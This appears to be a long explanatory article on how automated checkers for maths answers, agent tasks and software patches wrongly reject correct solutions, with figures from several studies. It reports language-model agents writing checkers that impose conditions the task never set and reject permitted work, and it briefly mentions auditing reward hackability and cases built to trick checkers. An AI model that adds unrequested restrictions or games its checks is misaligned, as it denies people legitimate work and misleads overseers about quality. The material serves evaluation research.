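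If a change to a reference answer preserves its meaning, the new version is as correct as the reference, so every rejection is false and nobody has to judge the answers one by one. Other changes deliberately alter the meaning to detect false acceptances. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. The acceptance rates below come from 31,266 variants with unchanged meaning.

Two of the configurations use Math-Verify, which converts both answers to SymPy objects before comparing them. By default it searches the text for LaTeX, such as `\frac{1}{2}`, but a user can set it to search only for plain expressions, such as 1/2. Its parser relies on ANTLR4, a separate component whose versions behave differently, so Xin used the same version throughout.

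The third configuration is a string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics code, which tidies both texts and compares them character by character. The last is the cascade described earlier, which uses SymPy only if its simpler comparisons fail.

| Configuration | Variants scored | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Symbolic cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
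| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The string normaliser has the highest acceptance rate in Xin's results, even though it does no mathematics. But Xin scores each configuration only on the forms its contract covers, so the numbers of variants differ, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The string normaliser's contract excludes sets and unreduced fractions, 2,696 variants in all, and the normaliser rejected all of them. Counting them would lower its acceptance rate to 87.0%, almost exactly the cascade's. The same correction lowers the plain-expression configuration's rate from 53.8% to about 42%, so the range on identical inputs is about 42% to 87%.

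The generated answers also affect the ranking. Without them, the normaliser accepts 87.8% and the cascade 88.3%, so the two change places, although Xin writes that the order stays the same.

### Full stops and line breaks

Most of Math-Verify's rejections came from changes to whitespace and punctuation, which caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain-expression one. Both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop or a line break when the reference was `\frac{1}{2}` alone. A guide from Hugging Face, the company behind Math-Verify, had reported that a standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the failures to LaTeX parsing. Xin argues that the problem is mostly untidy text, which is much easier to fix than a parser's grammar.

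The 93% partly reflects what Xin chose to test, though. Half of the variants (15,704 of 31,266) changed whitespace and punctuation, while only 634 involved sets. The LaTeX configuration failed on both kinds at nearly the same rate, 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation and 37.5% for sets. In a benchmark where most answers are sets, full stops would therefore account for a much smaller share of the failures. When a model puts its final answer in a box, the full stop usually comes after the box, where a good extraction rule would ignore it.

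The audit doesn't establish a lower bound on the false rejections that occur with real model outputs, though Xin considers it one. As Xin acknowledges, models don't produce all the variants equally often. A model that never ends its boxed answer with a full stop or line break will avoid the most common fault.

### The cascade that was never wrong

The symbolic cascade returned a verdict on 27,299 of the equivalent variants and accepted all of them. It returned no verdict on the other 3,967 because its parser failed. Xin shows this by counting rejections separately from missing verdicts. A single error rate would make the cascade's equality test look poor.

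Unreduced fractions account for 2,062 of the lost variants, more than half. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fraction of this kind in its example of a false rejection, in which a checker marks 12/36 wrong because the reference is 1/3. The cascade rejected none of the 2,062 variants, but only because it never compared them. The equality test would have handled them correctly, since SymPy reduces fractions automatically. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted them all.

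The audit contains very little evidence about how reliable the cascade's equality test is, because nearly all the variants that reached it were easy. The string normaliser disagreed with the cascade on only about 110 (0.4%) of the 27,299 variants that the cascade judged. The rest were so similar to the reference that tidying the text was enough. In total, the normaliser rejected about 4,080 of the 31,266 variants. The cascade accepted about 110 of these and failed to parse the others, so when an answer needed more than text matching, the parser usually failed before the equality test could run.

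### Rates on answers that models wrote

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on several models' answers to 1,000 questions from each of four collections of mathematics problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, decided whether each answer matched the reference.

The table shows how often each checker accepts correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. VERL's checker mainly matches strings. The other two also interpret LaTeX, so they can compare formulas mathematically.

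| Problems | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Average of the four | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| General science | 35% | 58% | 47% |

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues emphasise is for the string matcher, which rejected about 14% of correct answers. Math-Verify rejected about 7%, because it interprets the formulas instead of comparing strings.

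It helped less in general science, a collection that includes physics and finance, where Math-Verify still rejected 53% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute these rejections to answers being more varied and less structured than in mathematics. For all three checkers, at least 98% of the accepted answers were correct, even in science.

In one published example of a false rejection, the question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon cross. The reference answer is Cₙ⁴, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two are equal, but a parser that doesn't support this notation could read the reference as a variable, Cₙ, raised to the fourth power. In another example, the reference is π/4 and the model answered 45°. No algebraic identity turns one into the other, so the checker has to recognize that the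 question is about an angle and that a plain number means radians.

Math-Verify rejected correct answers from stronger models more often. It accepted about 92% of correct answers from the two reasoning models, and a higher percentage from two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because the stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to check.

GPT-4o's judgements are not perfect either. Two people checked 1,000 of them and mostly agreed, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.98, or roughly four disagreements for every 100 answers that both GPT-4o and the people considered correct. On the three easier collections, Math-Verify rejected only 5–6% of the answers that GPT-4o judged correct, so if GPT-4o accepted a few wrong answers, some of those rejections may have been justified.

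### What the 38% refers to

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number, finding that over 38% of the responses the checker rejected were correct. The abstract's wording, "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives", suggests a share of all responses, but the body of the paper makes clear that the figure covers only the rejected ones.

Xu and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that can recognise some equivalent formulas. Two language models reviewed these responses, and a response counted as correct only if both approved it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct.

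The paper doesn't give the share of correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected, but we can estimate it from the paper's numbers. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of these, so it accepted at most about 774,000. If it accepted that many and all were correct, it rejected 87,000 out of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since the 774,000 also include responses without a boxed answer.

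The 38.5% can be roughly compared with a figure from Huang and colleagues, which is also a share of rejected answers. As a baseline for model judges, they randomly guessed True or False for answers that Math-Verify had rejected. On average, about 17% of the answers guessed True were correct. Because the guesses were random, this is also a noisy estimate of the share of Math-Verify's rejections that were wrong.

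Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% on MATH500 and no false positives. This rate is a share of correct answers, so it can be compared with the 10% estimated for Prime Verifier. Xin attributes a rate "near 38%" to Cai and colleagues, which looks like a mix-up with the figure from *TinyV*.

### Functions, sets and equations

Most answers in these collections are short. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built PrincipiaBench, a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found early on that Math-Verify often failed on such answers.

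In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the reference answer is −4ni and the model wrote −4in. They attribute the failure to the order of the letters and to the typesetting of the i, which is upright in the reference and italic in the model's answer. The order is unlikely to matter, because SymPy sorts the factors of an ordinary product when it creates one. The typesetting is a better explanation. If the parser treats the upright and italic i as different symbols, it produces two different expressions, and no equality test can correct that error.

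Another example is an infinite product. The reference answer is

The generating function is (2t²/(1 − t²)) · ∏ₙ≥₁ 1/(1 − tⁿ)

and the model's answer is the same formula with the letter m instead of n, the range written as "m = 1 to ∞", and no introductory words. The words are a problem for extraction, and the notation n ≥ 1 under the product sign is a problem for the parser. The change of letter could also defeat the comparison itself, because SymPy's == treats products with different index letters as different. A checker should ignore the name of an index, which is only a placeholder, but it can't ignore letters in general, since t and n mean different things here. Several faults can therefore affect the same answer, and removing one of them wouldn't necessarily change the verdict.

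To choose a checker for the benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues compared Math-Verify with o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, as a model judge. They sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed, 100 that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted, and had two people grade each one. The graders agreed on 168 answers, which became a test set called Principia VerifyBench. Math-Verify was right on 5.95% of these answers and o3 on 94.05%.

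These two percentages add up to 100 because the test set contains only answers on which the two checkers disagree, so exactly one of them is right each time. Random guessing would score about 50%. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that this selection works against Math-Verify, and they conclude only that o3 is more likely to be right when the two disagree. The following breakdown comes from the published precision and recall.

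| Verdicts | Answers | Math-Verify right | o3 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify rejects, o3 accepts | 75 | 5 | 70 |
| Math-Verify accepts, o3 rejects | 93 | 5 | 88 |

The upper row contains 70 false rejections by Math-Verify, and the lower row contains 88 false acceptances. The false acceptances are more surprising, because Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer. When an answer is long, Math-Verify may extract and compare only a part that happens to match, though Aggarwal and colleagues don't print any of these cases. They sampled the same number of disagreements in each direction, so the table doesn't show which kind of error is more common, or how common either is among all answers.

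Other model judges also did well on the 168 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judged 95.24% of them correctly, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judged 92.26% correctly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specifically to verify answers reached 82.74%. These judges had no part in selecting the answers, so their scores need not mirror Math-Verify's. But all the scores leave out the 32 answers on which the two people disagreed, which were probably among the hardest.

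### Why the figures differ

The table converts the published figures, where possible, to the share of correct answers rejected.

| Study | Checker | Published figure | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin, rewritten references | Four configurations | 53.8–95.2% accepted | 4.8–46.2%, including missing verdicts |
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | Math-Verify | 88–95% recall | 5–12% |
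| Huang and colleagues, science | Math-Verify | 47% recall | 53% |
| Xu and colleagues | Prime Verifier | 38.5% of rejections false | About 10% or more |
| Cai and colleagues | A rule-based checker | 10.4% false negatives | 10.4% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Math-Verify | Right in 5.95% of selected cases | Unknown |

Most of the apparent conflict between these figures comes from their different denominators. On mathematics problems with mostly short answers, checkers that can interpret formulas rejected between one in twenty and one in eight correct answers from real models. The 38.5% figure looks far worse because it covers only rejected answers, and the 5.95% figure because it covers only disputed ones.

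Some of the remaining variation comes from the answers themselves. Compared with MATH, Math-Verify's loss was more than twice as high on the harder Skywork-OR1 problems and more than ten times as high in science. Xu and colleagues also found large differences within one dataset. In problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were false.

Verdicts also depend on how a library is configured. Xin's two versions of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent variants. The LaTeX version accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, while the plain-expression version accepted 8.0%. The LaTeX version accepted every answer in scientific notation, and the plain-expression version accepted none. Some of the contracts don't cover these forms, but a user who chooses the wrong setting still loses the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a training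 recipe called Tülu 3, where the method of answer extraction alone shifted MATH scores by up to 10 points, about as much as the entire false rejection rate in several of these studies.

The studies use different standards of correctness. In Xin's audit, a variant is correct by construction. Huang and colleagues use one model to label answers. Xu and colleagues use two and count an answer as correct only if both label it correct, which makes their count more cautious. They read 200 of the responses that both models had labeled correct and found one mistake. They didn't report a similar check of the responses they excluded, so the true number of false rejections could be higher than 87,000.

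Some of the answers that Xu and colleagues describe as correct only approximately equal the reference. Their list of false rejections includes 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%. Both would be wrong under a strict definition of value equality, and rejecting 85.71 is right if the question asks for an exact value.

### How much of the loss comes from the equality test

In Xin's audit, the equality test caused hardly any of the rejections of correct answers. The cascade rejected none at that step. In the LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, sets caused 3.8%, and different ways of writing brackets caused nearly all of the rest. Of these, only the set failures could plausibly have come from the comparison, so the equality test probably caused less than 4% of the failures. However, these results are for variants that needed little algebra.

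Xu and colleagues provide better evidence about real answers because they sorted the false rejections by cause. They defined seven classes and had a language model, Grok-3-mini, assign the affected problems to them. The most common class was differences in language, followed by formatting and notation. Different algebraic forms of the same expression were a separate class outside the top three.

A few of their examples show where such answers fail:

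| Reference answer | Model's answer | What the checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Any odd number of participants | odd | To understand the words |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 | To ignore the names |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | To know the unit from the question |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | To convert an inequality to an interval |
| (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | To parse both formulas |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 | To compare two algebraic numbers |

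Only the last two rows concern the equality of two expressions, and both belong to classes for which reliable tests exist. SymPy sorts the terms of a sum, so the two polynomials become the same tree once parsed. If a checker rejects the answer in the polynomial row, the comparison is probably not at fault.

The fourth row is harder to classify. A parser may read both answers without an error but produce an interval from one and an inequality from the other. The comparison then returns False because the checker has no rule for converting one type of object to the other, and a better simplifier wouldn't help. The same is true of 45° and π/4. If these cases count as errors of the equality test, it accounts for a considerable share of the wrongly rejected answers, since notation was one of the three most common classes, but its share is small if they count as missing conventions.

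For short answers, the available evidence suggests that text handling and missing conventions cause most false rejections, and failed simplification causes few. It doesn't support an exact percentage, because none of these studies took a sample of false rejections, entered both answers in SymPy by hand, and reran the checker's equality test. Any answer that passed this test would be a case where extraction or parsing had failed.

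This ranking may not hold for long formulas. In the tests by Shalyt and colleagues and by Greiner-Petter and colleagues, simplification failed on many expressions that the parser had accepted. The same could happen with the functions and equations in PrincipiaBench, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't break down their 70 false rejections by cause.

The rates also do not apply to a program like the one for 9 & 2, which had no LaTeX to parse and no full stop to remove.

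## Checkers written by language models

In a problem on the programming-contest website Codeforces, a program must split a phone number of up to 100 digits into groups of two or three, separated by hyphens. For 482915, both 48-29-15 and 482-915 are correct. The program needs to print only one valid grouping, but a checker has to accept any of them, and a 100-digit number has more than 600 billion valid groupings.

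*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for a problem that asks for a number to be split into groups with hyphens. Comparing answers with one stored grouping would reject nearly all of the correct ones. The checker instead tests whether the answer contains only digits and hyphens, whether every group has two or three digits, and whether the groups join up to form the original number. These are exactly the conditions of the problem, so every answer that meets them is correct. The checker would accept wrong answers if it omitted a condition and reject correct ones if it added another restriction.

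The small model that wrote the program for 9 & 2 had an easier job because that question has only one correct value. The job is harder when a task doesn't list its conditions. People now use language models as agents, which take many steps and use software tools to do tasks such as changing a customer's order or repairing a program. Such a task usually has several good solutions, and the instructions rarely specify what may vary.

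### How VerifierBench tests checkers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write checkers for tasks of this kind. Each agent received a task's instructions and software environment and wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any attempt at the task. The agent could test the program on its own trial solutions, but never saw the reference solution or the cases on which Yin and colleagues later ran the program.

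The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. Of these tasks, 95 require the solver to call software tools with the right arguments, 80 require it to bring about a result in a simulated system (such as a shop's order database), and 47 require it to repair a program. The table shows the 4,993 hidden cases.

| Hidden cases | Number | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | PASS |
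| Correct solutions with irrelevant changes, such as formatting | 840 | PASS |
| Other correct ways of doing the task | 504 | PASS |
| Unfinished, incomplete or slightly wrong solutions | 2,629 | FAIL |
| Attempts to trick the checker | 798 | FAIL |

Yin and colleagues labeled each case when they constructed it, before running any checker. They then screened the labels, along with the checkers that came with the benchmarks, in six ways:

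- They ran the benchmark's checker on every case and compared its verdict with the label.
- They repeated the runs to make sure that the verdicts stayed the same.
- They traced every recorded verdict to the exact case and program version behind it.
- They looked for identical inputs with opposite labels.
- They confirmed that the cases would expose a checker that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution.
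- They altered one condition of the benchmark's checker at a time and confirmed that the verdict on some case changed.

When a label and a verdict disagreed, Yin and colleagues went back to the task's requirements. The screening removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in the benchmarks themselves. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another five, the answer key conflicted with a rule that lets the solver leave out arguments with default values. They acknowledge that the screening doesn't prove that every remaining label is right. A label and the benchmark's checker could still agree because both contain the same mistake.

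### Accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones

Most of the cases are wrong solutions, so a program that always returns FAIL would give the right verdict 68.6% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Yin and colleagues use a balanced score:

score = % of correct solutions accepted + % of wrong solutions rejected − 100

The score is the percentage of correct solutions accepted plus the percentage of wrong solutions rejected, minus 100, with both percentages averaged over the 222 tasks. A program that always returns PASS or always returns FAIL scores 0, and a perfect checker scores 100. The checkers by GPT-6-Astra accepted 67.4% of the correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of the wrong ones, which gives 62.0. The published score is 62.1 because it comes from unrounded figures.

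This was the highest score among the 19 models. The table shows the top three and the models with the highest and lowest rates.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
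| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Across the 19 models, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones. For every model, most of the correct solutions that did not pass got an explicit FAIL. The rest got no verdict because the checker crashed or ran out of time.

The share of correct solutions that the models' checkers accepted varied widely by task, averaging 79.2% for tool calls, 40.2% for program repairs and 27.7% for results in a simulated system. The checkers may have done worst on simulated systems because an agent can reach the same result in a system such as a shop's database by many routes, whereas a tool call is short and has a fixed structure.

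The scores also depend on the harness, the software that manages an agent's model calls and tools. All the results above come from a harness called Pi. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 in Pi to 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the best result of all. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 in Pi to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

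### Checkers that reject everything

Very few of the checkers written by GPT-6-Astra accept about two thirds of the correct solutions to their task, even though the acceptance rate across them is 67.4%. Yin and colleagues generated further sets of checkers with this model and kept full records of how it wrote them. In one set of 222, 123 checkers accepted every correct solution, 76 accepted none and 23 accepted some.

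All but one of the 76 programs returned FAIL on every case they checked, whether the answer was right or wrong. These 75 programs caused 551 of the 587 false rejections in the set (93.9%). Across the records of nine models, such programs caused 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

A program that rejects everything also rejects every wrong solution, which inflates the rejection rates in the table. In the set of 222, the checkers accepted 64.0% of correct solutions and rejected 95.0% of wrong ones. Without the 75 programs that rejected everything, these figures become about 97% and 92%. Leaving out the worst failures necessarily raises the acceptance rate, so 97% isn't a fair measure of the model's ability.

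Irrelevant changes had little effect on acceptance. In the main results, GPT-6-Astra's checkers accepted 69% of the reference solutions and 68% of the versions with irrelevant changes. In Xin's audit of answer checkers, by contrast, full stops and line breaks caused most of the failures. GPT-6-Astra's checkers accepted fewer of the solutions that did the task another way (57%), but these cases are not spread evenly over the tasks.

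### Conditions that the task never set

Yin and colleagues read the code of selected checkers to find out why they rejected correct solutions. They call a condition an "unjustified check" if it rejects solutions that the instructions, tool definitions and environment rules permit.

In one example, an agent in a simulated bank has to submit a customer's application for a credit card and record why the customer is closing an account. GPT-6-Astra's checker listed the tools a solution may use and treated the use of any other tool as an unauthorised change to the bank's records. A solution that also alters unrelated records should fail, but the list left out a read-only tool, allowed by the task, that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions in the hidden cases used this tool, and the checker rejected them all for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without running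 any of them in the simulated bank.

In the other example, the checker rejected a value because of how the solution expressed it. The task is to analyse two DNA sequences for insertions, deletions and substitutions, with a tool that has an optional argument called mutation_type. According to the tool's definition, a call that leaves out this argument means "insertion". So a solver can request that analysis either by writing "insertion" or by writing nothing. The checker, by Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus, looked up the argument with this expression:

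```python
actual_args.get(key, "")
```

If the argument is missing, the expression returns an empty string. The checker compared this string with "insertion" and returned FAIL. It accepted the five correct solutions that wrote the argument out and rejected the four that relied on the default. This is the same fault of comparing forms, but without any algebra. Both calls have the same meaning, and the checker could have accepted both by filling in the default before comparing.

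Some of GPT-6-Astra's checkers had similar faults. One accepted currencies only in ISO format, another accepted only numeric device identifiers, and a third could not decode some spacing commands in TeX, the system on which LaTeX is built.

### Why the agents' own tests missed these faults

Yin and colleagues traced 119 false rejections by 16 of GPT-6-Astra's checkers to unjustified checks. The agents had tested all 16 before submitting them, but they tested eight only on solutions that the unjustified check allows. The other eight never accepted a correct solution.

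An agent's checker for a repair to Django, a Python framework for websites, passed the agent's own tests but rejected all four correct patches (sets of code changes) in the hidden cases. The checker rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The same rule covered two files that can affect how tests run, so its purpose was probably to stop patches from tampering with the tests. But one of Django's ordinary source files is also named `__init__.py`, and all four correct patches changed it. The agent's tests didn't reveal the fault because its trial patch changed a different file, `query.py`. The agent fixed several technical problems until this patch passed and its deliberately wrong patches failed, and then submitted the checker.

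Only a correct patch to `__init__.py` could have revealed the problem. More trial patches to `query.py` would not have helped, and neither would more wrong patches, because those should get a FAIL whether or not the condition is justified. The rule also wasn't needed to catch wrong patches, since GPT-6-Astra's three other checkers for this task rejected all ten wrong patches and accepted all four correct ones.

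A checker that passed its test can be less accurate than one whose test was never completed. GPT-5.6-sol wrote two checkers for a task about cancelling restaurant bookings, one in Codex and one in Pi. Both could read each solution's calls as structured data and as the original text. The Codex checker also required the text to be valid JSON, which the task didn't ask for. Its trial solution contained only structured data, so the test passed without exercising this requirement. In the hidden cases, the text began with a call containing `bookingId='R123'`, which is Python notation, and the checker rejected all seven correct solutions. A technical problem kept the agent from completing its test in Pi, but the Pi checker accepted all seven. Both checkers rejected all 20 wrong solutions.

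The bank checker is one of the eight that had never accepted a correct solution. Its agent tried a solution it believed to be correct, but the solution failed because the agent had used up its 20 runs in the environment and the checker could no longer replay it. Even a successful replay couldn't have exposed the missing tool, because the solution didn't use the dispute lookup. The agent still submitted the checker and acknowledged in its final message that the testing was incomplete, as did the other seven agents. Three of those seven agents' checkers had to recognise the office items in an online order, but their keyword lists omitted headphones. For one order with a keyboard, headphones and an office chair, the checker counted two office items instead of three. Together, the eight checkers rejected all 72 correct solutions they received.

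Letting the model reason for longer didn't solve the problem. In Pi, moving from the lower reasoning setting to the higher one raised the number of tasks in which agents exceeded their allowance from 4 to 77, out of the 127 tasks that had one, while the score rose only from 59.0 to 59.5. In Claude Code, the number rose from 21 to 98 and the score fell from 60.5 to 59.2.

These 16 checkers don't show how common unjustified checks are. Yin and colleagues picked them because they explain observed failures, and counted only cases in which the task clearly permits what the checker rejected. The four sets of checkers they drew on contain 888 programs and 2,257 false rejections, so the 119 rejections are about 5% of the total. Many of the other false rejections may have a different cause. A checker that catches its own internal error and returns FAIL, like the Python pattern shown earlier, would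 also reject everything if the error occurred on every input. Yin and colleagues also didn't rerun the checkers without the unjustified checks, so some of the rejected solutions might have failed on another condition anyway.

### Tests that models wrote for software repairs

The usual checker for a patch is a set of tests that run the patched program and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. Agents often write such tests while they work and use them to decide whether a patch is good enough.

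*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of tests written by language models on 619 software problems. It used 82,579 patches written by agents, and counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6-sol's tests got everything right more often than any other model's, but on only 9.2% of the problems. On those, they detected the original fault, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. This standard is hard to meet because the average problem has 133 patches, and the study excluded problems that all its trial models found easy.

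One of the paper's examples contains an unjustified check. Users of the web server Caddy had reported that it failed to start if a setting called default_bind listed more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that correctly failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference patch. But the test also required an error message if the setting was empty, which the bug report never mentioned, and it therefore rejected a correct patch. The test also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that counts as incorrect. The bug report doesn't mention the order either, so the official tests may be at fault here, and some of the measured errors may not be the model's.

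In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, write additional tests to catch patches that existing tests accept but that don't fix the problem. Before using each new test, Rajan ran it on the reference patch, which the benchmark lists as correct. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed and 6 gave no usable result. Excluding those six, 61.9% of the tests rejected the reference patch.

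Most of these tests seem to have been plainly broken, judging from a small sample. Rajan re-examined six defective tests that a model judge had approved and found a bug in each, such as a wrong import path, an argument given twice, or an expected result that was the opposite of the documented behaviour. The 61.9% figure comes from only 11 software problems. A test that failed on the reference patch also triggered another attempt at the same problem, so a few difficult problems could account for many of the failures.

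Running a new test on the reference patch catches bugs like these, but it doesn't catch a test that accepts only the reference patch. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a system that uses the reference patch to generate stricter tests for a benchmark of 500 problems. Its developers inspected all the problems and found that 53 had new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. The 53 problems are about 11% of the benchmark, but this isn't the share of correct patches that the tests would have rejected.

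### Tests that people wrote

People wrote the original tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that SWE-ABS extends. Each problem comes from a fault report in an open-source Python project, and its tests come from the pull request (the proposed code change) that fixed the fault. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the tests in the first version of SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. OpenAI therefore asked three software engineers to review each of 1,699 problems, and published 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

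Many faults survived the review. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers looked at each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description doesn't mention.
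- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

In a problem from Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The developers happened to create a function with this name when they fixed the fault, but the problem description doesn't mention it. A correct patch without such a function fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In a problem from SymPy, the original pull request fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the description covers only one. The tests cover all three, so models often repaired the described fault and still failed.

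The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model had trouble solving. A test that rejects correct solutions is one cause of such trouble. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public problems to be broken, while software engineers found 249. These totals include problems whose tests are too weak, so not all of them involve rejecting correct solutions. According to OpenAI, some tests are too strict because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to define what every solution must do.

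Human-written tests can also be too lenient. Rajan found that the tests for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified problems accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its general type. They describe the 61.9% of defective tests as a trade of false acceptances for false rejections.

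### Contest checkers by models and people

In CodeHacker, the source of the phone-number example, a language model writes a checker, looks for wrong answers that it accepts and correct answers that it rejects, and then revises it. People write or repair the checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems where checking an answer is itself hard to program. Shi and colleagues also reviewed every revised checker by hand for their published benchmark.

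The revised checkers were tested on 1,000 contest problems that need a special checker, often because several outputs are valid. They accepted 96.6% of correct programs, compared with 95.5% for the dataset's existing checkers. They also rejected a larger share of wrong programs (84.0%, up from 82.1%), so the higher acceptance rate did not come from being more lenient.

Even the existing checkers accepted a far larger share of correct solutions than those in VerifierBench, probably mainly because a contest problem has to state exactly what a valid output looks like, while an instruction to a shop's agent does not. Some of the remaining 3.4% may not be false rejections, because Shi and colleagues count a program as correct if the original dataset does, and the original tests may have missed mistakes in some of those programs.

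## What false rejections do to selection, training and scores

When a developer samples several answers and keeps one that passes the checker, a false rejection does no harm as long as another correct answer passes. In training, a false rejection changes what the model learns, and on a benchmark it lowers the score. In all three uses, the effect depends on whether the errors are random or recur on the same questions.

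### Choosing among several answers

Kang and colleagues derive the success rate for choosing one of N sampled answers with a checker that returns only True or False. They assume the model is right half the time and the checker errs independently on each answer. The procedure picks at random from the accepted answers, or from all N if the checker rejects every one.

With the error rates ρ⁻ (false rejection) and ρ⁺ (false acceptance), the checker accepts a sampled answer with probability

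u = (1 − ρ⁻ + ρ⁺)/2.

An accepted answer is correct with probability (1 − ρ⁻)/(2u), and a rejected one with probability ρ⁻/(2(1 − u)). The checker rejects all N answers with probability (1 − u)ᴺ, so

P(success) = [1 − (1 − u)ᴺ] · (1 − ρ⁻)/(2u) + (1 − u)ᴺ · ρ⁻/(2(1 − u)).

A checker that rejects 90% of wrong answers is given four samples, each with a 50% chance of being correct. If it also accepts 90% of correct answers, its chance of accepting a sample is u = 0.5, and the success rate is 0.9375 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1 = 85.0%. If it accepts only 60% of correct answers, u falls to 0.35. The chance that it rejects all four samples then rises from 6% to 18%, and the success rate falls to 0.8215 × 0.857 + 0.1785 × 0.308 = 75.9%.

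More samples make up for most of this loss, because each new correct answer has another 60% chance of passing. The checker rejects one correct answer with probability 0.4, but four in a row with probability 0.4⁴, or about 3%. This reasoning fails if the checker rejects every correct answer to some questions. If it accepts all correct answers to 60% of the questions and none to the other 40%, its overall acceptance rate is still 60%, but more samples don't recover any of the loss.

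| Samples | 90% accepted, random errors | 60% accepted, random errors | 60% accepted, errors tied to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 75.9% | 69.5% |
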